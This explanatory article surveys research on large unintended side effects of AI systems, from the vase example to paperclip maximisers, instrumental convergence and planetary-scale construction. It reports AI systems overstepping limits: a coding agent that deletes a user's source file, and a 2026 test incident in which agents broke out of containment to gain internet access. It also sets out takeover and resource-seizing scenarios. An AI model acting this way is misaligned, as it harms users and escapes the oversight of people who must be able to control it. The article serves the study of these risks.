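# Preventing large unintended side effects when AI systems build in the physical world

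## What is a side effect, and what makes one large?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes but that is not part of its task or included in its goal. Most side effects are minor, but some could be very large if AI systems come to plan and carry out construction. A system that builds mines, dams, factories and power stations to reach a harmless goal could ruin a river basin or alter the atmosphere without anyone intending it. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, including penalizing changes to the world, limiting how hard a system pursues its goal, predicting a project's effects before building begins, and having people set limits on size, speed and permanence. Much of this work started from far smaller cases, the best known of which involves a vase.

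### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over whenever that is quicker than going round. In a later version of the example, from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), the robot only has to reach a purple door. Alice, the person who sends it there, forgets to mention vases, and the shortest path to the door runs through one.

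The robot is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Its *objective* is the function of outcomes that its designers built or trained it to maximize (the literature also uses "reward function" and "utility function"). The *state* is a description of the room at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. A *policy* is the agent's rule for assigning each state an action, or a probability for each available action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write this out as a loop. At time t the agent receives the state s_t, draws an action a_t from its policy π(a_t | s_t) and receives the reward r(s_t, a_t). The probability of each possible next state depends on s_t and a_t. An ideal agent follows whichever policy earns the most reward over time. The broken vase is a *side effect*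 because the robot causes it, the task doesn't call for it, and r contains no term for it.

An agent that maximises its reward will cause a side effect for any gain, however small, if the reward doesn't count the side effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test puzzles on small grids, in most of which an agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step. Suppose the vase is in a room with this scoring, and the straight path, which breaks it, takes five steps while the path around it takes seven. The agent goes straight, because that earns 45 points and going around earns 43. The puzzles also have a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer cares about. In one puzzle, this score drops by 10 points if the agent pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. With the same deduction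 for a broken vase, the straight path is worth 35 to the designer and the detour is still worth 43, so the agent gains 2 points by a choice that lowers the designer's score by 8.

Present-day software agents produce the same pattern. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) describes a coding agent whose user asks for a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the material if it is run again. The agent's script merges the files correctly, then empties the source file. Running the script again adds nothing, but the user has lost the source file.

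### What the objective leaves out

The designer can take off points for breaking the vase, but would also have to think of the other damage the robot may do, such as shorting an electrical socket or gouging the wall.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the difficulty by splitting the intended objective in two:

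R(s) = R_task(s) + R_env(s)

The task part, R_task, rewards the robot for being at the purple door. The environment part, R_env, covers preferences about how the robot should treat its surroundings, whatever its task. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right because they are thinking about the task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen. People forget most of it because, as Shah and colleagues point out, the world already satisfies these preferences, so a designer looking at an intact vase may not think to ask that it stay intact.

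Both papers connect this to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a reasoning program that has two rules, one for how painting changes an object's colour and one for how moving changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the program can infer only that it is in the garden, because its rules allow for the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer therefore also has to write down what each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

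Logicians have more or less solved this version of the problem. They assume by default that an action doesn't change a property unless there is evidence that it does. This rule is called the "common sense law of inertia."

The solution does not stop the robot from breaking the vase. It helps a machine predict what *will* stay the same, but the robot's problem is with what *should* stay the same. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) stresses that its robot has a complete model of the room. The robot correctly predicts that its path will break the vase and takes that path anyway.

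A matching default for values would be that nothing should change unless the task requires it. Impact penalties roughly follow this idea by subtracting from the agent's objective as it changes more of the world. Such a default needs exceptions, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. An agent can cross a room without breaking a vase if it takes a little longer, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the broken eggs are an intended effect. An unavoidable effect can still be a side effect, however. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that can't avoid splashing pedestrians because every road to its destination has puddles, and still counts the splashing as a side effect. Large construction projects often have unavoidable effects too. A dam has to flood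 the valley behind it, and whether the flooding is an intended effect or a side effect depends on what the people who ordered the dam knew and accepted.

### Damage with other causes

A robot may break a vase for many reasons, and its objective is only one of them. Lindner and colleagues focus on the side effects that would still occur if the agent followed the best possible policy for its reward function.

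This test excludes accidents that occur while an agent learns by trial and error. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways of mopping. A robot that already had the best policy would not need to experiment.

Harm caused by incompetence doesn't count as a side effect either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that correctly infers that its user wants to keep a file and then clicks Delete instead of Save. Better knowledge would prevent the first failure, and more accurate clicking would prevent the second. Neither would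 stop a robot from breaking the vase, and a more capable robot may well find the path through it sooner.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets, uses the term "collateral damage" for the changes an agent makes beyond what the user authorised. Its office tasks contain only benign requests, so this damage differs from misuse, where somebody intends the harm.

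These distinctions are less clear in practice. Saisubramanian and colleagues define side effects more broadly than Lindner and colleagues, including undesired effects that result from ignorance. They cite self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Avoiding obstacles was a good objective, but the cars had no information that edging forward makes the birds fly off. In construction, ignorance and a deficient objective probably go together, because an agent whose objective omits groundwater has little reason to find out where the groundwater is.

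### Extent, duration and reversibility

A side effect can be large in at least three ways. *Extent* is how much of the world changes, and for how many people. *Duration* is how long the change lasts if nobody intervenes. *Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo it, and at what cost. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly uses a scale of agents' impact that runs from localised, temporary effects to the reshaping of a whole environment. Saisubramanian and colleagues list reversibility, severity and frequency among seven properties of side effects.

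Here is roughly where four cases fall.

| Case | Extent | Duration | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken vase | One object in one room | Permanent | Nobody can restore it, though a shop may sell another |
| A polluted river | The water downstream and the people who drink or fish from it | Often years; decades where poisons settle in the mud | Largely reversible once the discharge stops, at a price |
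| A regional water system | Up to millions of people and their farmland | Decades to centuries | Partial: reservoirs refill, but land that sinks over a drained aquifer mostly stays down |
| The global climate | Everyone | Centuries to many thousands of years | Mostly irreversible on a human timescale; extinct species do not return |

The vase is unusual because it does very badly on reversibility but hardly registers on extent. Krakovna and colleagues show that if a penalty ignores extent and depends only on whether the agent can get back to the earlier state, it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. The penalty is then the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that had already broken one would have no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

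Whether a side effect is reversible also depends on how finely one describes the state. If the vase was made in a factory, an identical one restores everything most owners care about, even though it is a different vase. An aquifer cannot be replaced in this way.

Extent is harder to define because it depends on what one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who invented the property of being a "fridgeon", which every particle has whenever his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe. A formula for extent has to exclude such changes, and less contrived versions of the problem arise in engineering. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state. They also show that counting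 an agent's options is not enough, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one yes-or-no choice. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot that merely moves about may alter the details of later weather, which usually matters to no one, whereas a hurricane would matter a great deal. A useful measure of extent therefore has to count changes in things people care about, and specifying those things is part of the work of writing R_env.

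A large effect is also not always harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. The system has reason to choose a reaction that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. A similar penalty would discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air as a by-product of its work, even though most people would welcome that.

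### Why large changes are presumed bad

The size of a side effect doesn't always match its harm, but the usual reason for worrying about size is that the world already suits people fairly well. Amodei and colleagues argue that a random change is therefore more likely to be very bad than very good.

Shah and colleagues argue that a robot can infer what a person cares about from the state of a room, without being told. For example, if Alice has been walking around a room for some time and a vase there is still intact, she most likely cares about the vase. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it by now, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over while taking a shorter route.

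The presumption against change fails in some well-understood cases. An owner who asks a robot to clean a messy room does not want the mess preserved. The present world also suits some people much better than others, and a village without clean water would welcome a large change to its supply.

Some good states last only if someone maintains them. Shah and colleagues tested this with a toy train that stops after ten time steps unless someone gives it a new battery, which Alice has been doing. A robot that is told only to reach the purple door, and is penalized for changing things, doesn't install the last battery, so the train stops. Doing nothing can be unsafe for similar reasons, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent that stops acting while driving a car on a highway. A regional water system also depends on continual upkeep of its pumps and treatment works.

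In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase is therefore no evidence that Alice cares about it, and the robot walks through it. This is the failure that matters most for large projects, because much of the natural world is in the same position as the vase. For nearly all of history, nobody could have changed the atmosphere or the ice sheets much, so we can infer very little about human preferences from their long survival.

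People did not arrange conditions such as the climate and sea level to suit themselves, so the case for leaving them alone has to rest on how people have adapted to them. Farms, ports and cities are where the rainfall and sea level made them workable. A large shift in either would leave many of them in the wrong place, and a fast one would leave little time to move them.

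## Why would a system with a harmless goal build on a planetary scale?

A capable agent with the goal of making paperclips or answering a mathematical question might undertake, on its own, a project big enough to shift rainfall or sea level, though nobody would order one for that purpose. The argument that an agent would do this has three steps.

1. More resources help. With more energy, materials, machines and computing power, an agent can reach almost any goal more fully, or at least be surer of reaching it.
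2. The objective contains no point at which the agent has done enough. If one more factory raises the expected score at all, building it beats not building it.
3. Nothing else in the objective counts against the factory. Like the vase, the forest on the site and the people who live there don't appear in the score.

If all three hold, the agent keeps building until it runs short of materials, energy or somewhere to shed its waste heat, or until somebody stops it.

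The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned the first step into a general claim about AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them, without implying any emotion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the pattern *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only because it helps with something else, as most people want money for what it buys. Bostrom claims that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones, including staying in operation, improving their own reasoning and technology, and acquiring resources.

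A harmless goal doesn't prevent a system from building on a planetary scale, because a system's goal and its ability are separate. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the task of filling a cauldron. A person would get bored and stop looking for better ways to fill it, but a programmer can easily write a search without that limit. Nate Soares was then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to control very capable AI.

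He and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had already modelled the third step mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). The model divides the world into regions, and the agent's objective depends on what happens in only some of them. They proved that the agent will still strip a region it is indifferent to if the extraction yields more resources than it uses up and those resources are useful elsewhere. The theorem is about idealised agents and doesn't establish how far the result applies to machines that people actually build.

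### From a broom to the oceans

The Greek writer Lucian told the first of these stories in the second century AD. In Goethe's version, the poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a magician's pupil enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath, forgets the word that stops it, and splits it with an axe, after which both halves fetch water. Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) retells this with Mickey Mouse and a cauldron. Soares treats the film as a case of a badly written objective. Mickey's program gives a score for a full cauldron, estimates the score each possible action would lead to, and picks one that scores well. Mickey also wants a dry floor, but the program has no term for that, so the broom keeps hauling water in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares told Nautilus that this is a better picture of AI risk than the *Terminator* films, because the broom does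 exactly the job it was given.

In the story, the brooms multiply by magic, but a real agent would have to buy, build or seize its extra equipment. So the story shows why an agent might put spare resources into a job that looks finished, but not why it would acquire more.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that a system with a harmless goal might build on a planetary scale to get more computing power. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report his example in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A program is given the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It finds that its computers are too slow, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build better ones. All of the damage comes from building the computers, since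 the answer itself would hurt nobody. This could happen only if the answer needed far more computing than already exists and the program could take control of mines, factories and power stations against human opposition.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined an AI that makes a product instead of answering a question. The AI is far more capable than people, and its top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Unlike Minsky's program, it can never finish its task, because ten billion paperclips always score higher than nine billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, used the same example on a mailing list in March 2003. Bostrom did not expect anyone to build this machine. He used it to show what follows if a system is powerful enough to overcome all resistance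 and its designers have given it a goal that leaves out nearly everything they value.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom grouped Minsky's case and the paperclip maker under the name *infrastructure profusion*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Infrastructure profusion* defines it as turning large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, in a way that blocks humanity's long-term potential. Ruining one valley with a dam is a serious side effect, but it falls far short of this definition. Most of the damage that AI-run construction could do lies between the two in scale.

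Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more physical version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI builds power plants and computers, uses them to build more, and continues until the heat they give off boils the oceans. People die because the planet becomes too hot for them, even if the AI gains nothing from their deaths. The earlier stories start from a carelessly written instruction, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI goals that nobody chose and that its makers can't read directly from the system. The scenario also depends on machines that can reproduce an industrial economy without human labour. If such machines are possible, almost any goal that more computing would serve leads the AI to build the same power plants.

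### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that giving the goal a fixed number does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent scores 1 if exactly one million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It makes them, and its counter reads 1,000,000. Counters make mistakes, so the agent is only 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. It can stop, or it can build a second inspection line that would find and correct nine out of ten remaining mistakes.

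- If it stops, its expected score is 0.999.
- If it builds the line, its expected score is 0.999 + (0.9 × 0.001) = 0.9999.

Most people would stop, because raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% isn't worth a building. The agent has no term for the cost of the building, so it prefers the higher chance just as firmly as it prefers success to failure. A third line that catches nine-tenths of what is left would raise the chance to 99.999%, and a fourth would raise it to 99.9999%, with each gain a tenth of the last but still above zero.

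Soares makes the same argument about the cauldron. The broom's objective is bounded, since extra buckets earn it nothing once the cauldron is full. The goal becomes open-ended because the broom maximises its *expected* score, which it can always raise slightly by becoming more certain that the cauldron is full.

Counting again with the same camera would soon stop helping, because the camera would repeat the same errors, so the agent would need different instruments. It might also guard the paperclips against rust and theft, or build computers to work out whether it has misunderstood what a paperclip is. Widening the target to between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still can't be certain that the count falls in that range.

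This shows that the agent always has something left to gain, but not that it would cover a planet in inspection lines to gain it. A huge project can also go wrong, for example by provoking people into shutting the agent down and melting the paperclips. Once the agent is 99.9999% sure it has finished the job, further work can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million, so any project with a larger chance than that of ruining the job scores worse than stopping. A finite goal therefore pushes an agent towards expansion much more weakly than an open-ended goal does. It leads to planetary building only if the agent is so powerful that expanding carries almost no risk for it.

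### The Riemann hypothesis, proved

Minsky's example is no longer entirely hypothetical. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He obtained it by patiently prompting one of the company's unreleased AI models, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the argument was finished on 16 November, about six weeks after OpenAI announced a related result on 6 October.

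Minsky's assumption that the problem would need a planet's worth of new supercomputers therefore turned out to be false. Existing computers were enough once the model and Alpöge found the right ideas. A machine whose only goal was the proof would also have had good reason to try better ideas first, since this usually takes fewer resources than building supercomputers.

The rest of Minsky's case remains untested. Alpöge was working with the model and deciding what to try next, and nobody had given it a single objective and control over the world's factories. An earlier episode comes a little closer to a test. Anthropic reports that a staff member told its model Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros of Riemann's function lie where the hypothesis places them,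 and an unreleased research version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Minsky's program would have responded to failure by seeking more computers, but Claude's attempt ended with a partial result. This is some evidence that a system can work on a very hard problem without treating everything around it as raw material, though it is weak evidence about what a system would do if it could acquire a data centre.

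The checking of the proof makes a good comparison with the million paperclips. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code over the following day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as the standard axioms of set theory are sound. The communities then declared full confidence and stopped. An agent that maximised its certainty would have kept checking, because the result still depended on those axioms being sound. People stop at such a point because they have other uses for their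 time and computers, which Minsky's program does not.

The hypothesis is also used in debates about AI as a measure of ability. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who calls it the mathematical result that people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Häggström quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". On this view the proof is alarming because the same methods may make AI better at AI research, so very capable systems may arrive sooner. This doesn't settle whether those systems will want more factories, but it makes the question more urgent.

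### Do trained systems maximise anything?

All of these thought experiments involve an agent that ranks every possible plan by a single score. Many researchers doubt that this describes today's AI systems, which are neural networks that developers adjust by training. Alex Turner, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), argues that rewarding a system during training strengthens whatever patterns of computation led to the reward. It doesn't follow that the trained system has reward as its goal, or has any single goal. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour can be described as maximising something. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of twitching, so a system can fit that description without having any reason to build a power station.

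In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler instead expects advanced AI to look more like a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with a bounded budget. In construction, one system might draft a design, another might estimate its cost, and people might decide whether to go ahead. None of them would aim to build as many dams as possible.

Soares partly agrees with the premise but draws a different conclusion. Natural selection shaped human brains only to pass on genes, but people ended up caring about love, food, beauty and much else, which is why they use birth control. A trained system may likewise end up with goals its designers never set. He adds that a modest overall goal does not guarantee modest behaviour if some part of the system is maximising something, such as its use of memory.

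The argument for expansion also applies to systems that aren't perfect maximisers, if they usually prefer a more reliable plan to a less reliable one, can easily get more resources, and give little weight to what they destroy. Customers will pay for the preference for reliable plans, because they want a contractor that finds another cement supplier when the first one cancels.

Some evidence of general resource-seeking has already appeared in software. In August 2026, researchers from the AI evaluation group METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated an incident in an OpenAI test. The test's designers had unintentionally made the tasks impossible to solve honestly, and hundreds of AI agents had broken out of their containment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because they reasoned it might be useful to the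 group. Internet access was not part of their task. These agents were far from building anything physical, but the incident makes it hard to argue that trained systems never acquire broad instrumental goals.

### Many firms and no mastermind

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how a similar outcome could come about without being any one system's goal. He imagines companies gradually handing management to AI. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they win business from the others. A network of them, which Critch calls the *production web*, forms in materials, property, construction and utilities. It also includes manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything given electricity, a site and the right inputs. In time these companies can supply one another with everything they need.

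Each company pursues a loose mixture of profit, size and market share. People eventually realise that the web of companies isn't serving them, but by then its facilities are everywhere, well defended, and linked to supplies that people depend on. The companies keep using things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until people can no longer survive.

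The three steps reappear here in a different form. More resources help a company to compete. No amount of growth is enough, because a company that stops growing loses ground to one that doesn't. Nobody in the web is responsible for the oxygen. Changing one objective would prevent the disaster in the paperclip story, but in Critch's story a company with a better objective would lose its customers to a company with a worse one. Critch therefore argues that making each AI obey its owner is not enough.

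Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed this in the discussion below the post. He argued that the companies' owners don't want to suffocate, so if their AI systems really were working for them, the systems would warn them early and help them agree on limits. His objection is strong against the end of the story, where everyone's interests coincide, but weaker against the middle, where the owners gain from each new plant and the people who lose their water live somewhere else. That already happens with ordinary companies. The writer Ted Chiang has suggested that technologists find the paperclip maker so convincing because they know companies that behave like it.

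The production web scenario is still quite speculative. Automated firms would have to become self-sufficient, and governments would have to fail for years to tax, regulate or break them up. But Critch shows that damage on this scale doesn't require one AI to defeat humanity, which many readers find the least plausible part of the earlier stories.

### Deadlines and costs

Even a true maximiser does not always expand. How much it expands depends on its goal, how far ahead it plans, and what it must give up to expand.

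*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) gives the best-known mathematical result on this. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, such as ones where an agent can either be shut down or keep many options, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep the options open. These include a vast number that no developer would choose, so the theorem doesn't establish how likely a real system is to have a reward function that favors keeping options open. The result is also strongest for agents that care about the distant future nearly as much as the present.

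The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow was more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), which also considers agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rational choice does favour options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and allow more choices later. He found no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

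A longer time horizon gives an agent more reason to expand. Suppose an agent has a machine that makes 100 paperclips a day. It can pause production for 30 days to build a second machine and then make 200 a day. Over H days it makes 100 × H paperclips if it doesn't build and 200 × (H − 30) if it does. Building produces more paperclips only if H is more than 60. An agent with a deadline in a month therefore has no reason to expand, but over a year the second machine raises its output from 36,500 to 67,000.

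Short deadlines therefore offer some protection, but they are poorly suited to large construction. A dam takes years to build and operates for decades. An agent that plans one well has to give weight to what happens in thirty years, and over that time a great deal of extra equipment is worth building.

Costs can restrain an agent even more strongly. Suppose the agent with its million paperclips values success at $1,000,000, and its objective subtracts whatever it spends. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% certainty is then worth $900, the next step $90, and the one after that $9. Removing all remaining doubt is worth at most $1,000, so the agent will buy a cheap recount and stop. For an agent with a bounded goal, subtracting costs in this way more or less answers the million-paperclip argument.

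Costs do much less to limit an agent whose goal is open-ended. If each paperclip is worth one cent and costs 0.8 cents to make, the agent gains by making another one, however many it already has. If it buys its steel from other people, rising prices will eventually stop it. If its own machines dig the ore and build the next machines, costs may not stop it, because each extra paperclip then costs it very little. Researchers have also proposed limiting the optimisation itself, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of taking the best one.

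A charge for resources also covers only the resources that someone bills for. A builder pays for steel, land and electricity, but often not for harming fish downstream or using the water under a neighbour's farm. An agent that minimises its costs will tend to use more of whatever is free.

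## Why does the stated goal fail to rule out the damage?

A stated goal can leave out things people take for granted, such as the oxygen in the air. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) imagines people asking a very capable machine to reverse ocean acidification, which is caused by rising carbon dioxide. The machine develops a catalyst that returns the oceans to their earlier acidity by making the sea and the air react very quickly. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

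The machine in Russell's story fulfilled a sensible request, but nobody had thought to mention oxygen. Losing a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen probably wouldn't kill everyone, although it does in the story. A breath at sea level would contain about as much oxygen as one now does at 2,400 metres, slightly higher than Mexico City. La Paz, at 3,600 metres, would be far worse off, with as little oxygen as there is today at 5,800 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. A larger loss would kill everyone, though, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

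### Why ignored variables go to extremes

Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system can affect n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He adds that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

An agent changes a variable its objective doesn't include when this helps with one the objective does include, just as it strips a region it is indifferent to for resources it can use elsewhere. The article *Edge instantiation* gives the example of an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces. The AI makes each face as small as it can, even though the objective doesn't mention size, because a given amount of material then makes more faces. The agent has no reason to interfere where no such link exists; for example, a program that proves theorems on a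 computer it already has gains nothing by harming fish.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions how general Russell's claim is. The claim is likely to hold when an agent maximises a quantity and so drives it to values that would not occur naturally. It may not hold when the agent only has to reach a plausible value, such as a factory's usual output. But holding a quantity steady is also a form of optimisation, as the essay's title suggests. For example, a flow of 500 cubic metres a second may be ordinary for a river, but keeping it at exactly 500 through floods and droughts would take enormous reservoirs.

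### A river, a lake and a theorem

Suppose a river supplies 100 units of water a year, and people divide it between crops (x) and a lake (y), so that x + y = 100. They value both, and each extra unit adds less than the one before:

U = √x + √y

At the start, the crops get 10 units and the lake gets 90. Somebody then gives an agent control of the canals and tells it to maximise the harvest, which depends only on x.

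| Water for crops | Water for the lake | Agent's score (√x) | Value to people (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.16 | 12.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The agent's score rises in every row. The value to people also rises until the water is evenly split, then falls, and ends below where it started. Anyone who judged the agent on its first few years would have concluded that the objective was good.

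Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a much more general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so raising any attribute indefinitely means lowering another. A person gives the agent an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The agent changes the world gradually until the objective approaches its maximum possible value.

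The first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal includes, so the process would not have settled.

Their main theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. For any level of utility one cares to name, however low, the agent eventually brings people below it, provided that two conditions hold:

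1. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with U(s) ≥ u is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because without it the guarantee fails for some objectives. When both conditions hold, the guarantee applies regardless of which attributes the person included or which algorithm the agent uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends posts. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective covers only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. Optimizing any other pair of attributes also eventually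 leads to a loss.

The second condition matters a lot in practice. The loss in the example stops at 10 because the amount of water in the lake can't fall below zero. If a law reserved 20 units for the lake, the agent would finish at 13.42, and people would be better off than when it started. The amount of oxygen can't fall below zero either, but everyone would die at that level.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020, questioned how well the paper's results apply to current real-world settings. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the agent pursues one fixed objective to the end. A builder that has a deadline or has to pay for its water might stop at any row of the table, including the best one. So the theorem is a good reason not to let an agent pursue an incomplete objective without limit, but it doesn't show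 that every incomplete objective leads to harm.

### The remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies and then combine them. The first is an agent that keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was. If its objective values the other attributes correctly, any gain in its score is a real gain for people. In the river example, this rule stops the agent from doing anything, because every extra unit for the crops has to come from the lake. The rule also requires the agent to protect things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognise as a hard problem.

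The second remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either revise the objective or switch the agent off. This requires a further assumption, because if the agent might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which gives up an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for its objective.

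The person can then tell the agent to work on whatever matters most at the margin. At the start of the river example, an extra unit of water is worth three times as much on the crops as in the lake, so "maximise the harvest" is the right instruction. At 50 units each, the two are worth the same, and the person should stop the agent or change its objective. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere when they try to redirect it. Both conditions are hard to meet in construction. A new dam can flood a valley in a single season, and changing the agent's instructions afterwards would not restore a flooded village.

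In the combined version, the agent holds most attributes fixed while it trades the one the person values most at the margin against the one they value least. The person updates this pair as the world changes. This process needs the demanding assumptions of both separate remedies. With some further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit, it reaches the best possible outcome.

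### Lists of forbidden harms

The law that reserves 20 units for the lake is a list of forbidden harms with one entry, and it works. But a longer list still leaves people exposed if it misses even one attribute that can fall far enough, because the theorem still applies. For example, an agent forbidden to drain the lake might pump the groundwater instead.

Russell describes a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car reaches 180 miles per hour and the passenger goes to prison. If the passenger also tells it to respect the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic, and may push other cars aside at the terminal. With enough additions to the instructions, the car drives more or less like a skilled person in a hurry.

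Russell explains that the method works for driving because the effects are local and engineers can find the missing rules in simulators, in millions of miles of supervised testing, and on the road. A project that alters the whole atmosphere can't be tested this way, and the first mistake may leave no chance to correct it. The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a summary of Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures, includes a version of the ocean story in which a future climate summit, COP36, makes the request. The delegates have allowed for the danger of narrow objectives, but the oxygen still disappears. They could have banned toxic by-products and protected every fish without thinking of the oxygen.

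Forbidding one method of causing harm also doesn't prevent the same harm by another method. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, reports another of Russell's examples, in which an AI told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level finds that the easiest way is to remove all the people. If its designers forbid killing, it might persuade people to have fewer children until nobody is left.

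A list of prohibitions also becomes outdated as abilities grow, because people write prohibitions against what they know somebody can do. Rules for builders in 1900 might have protected a river from a mill, but they probably wouldn't have mentioned changing the rainfall over the river's source, because no builder could do that. An agent that invents new catalysts and machines also creates new ways to do harm that its designers didn't know to forbid.

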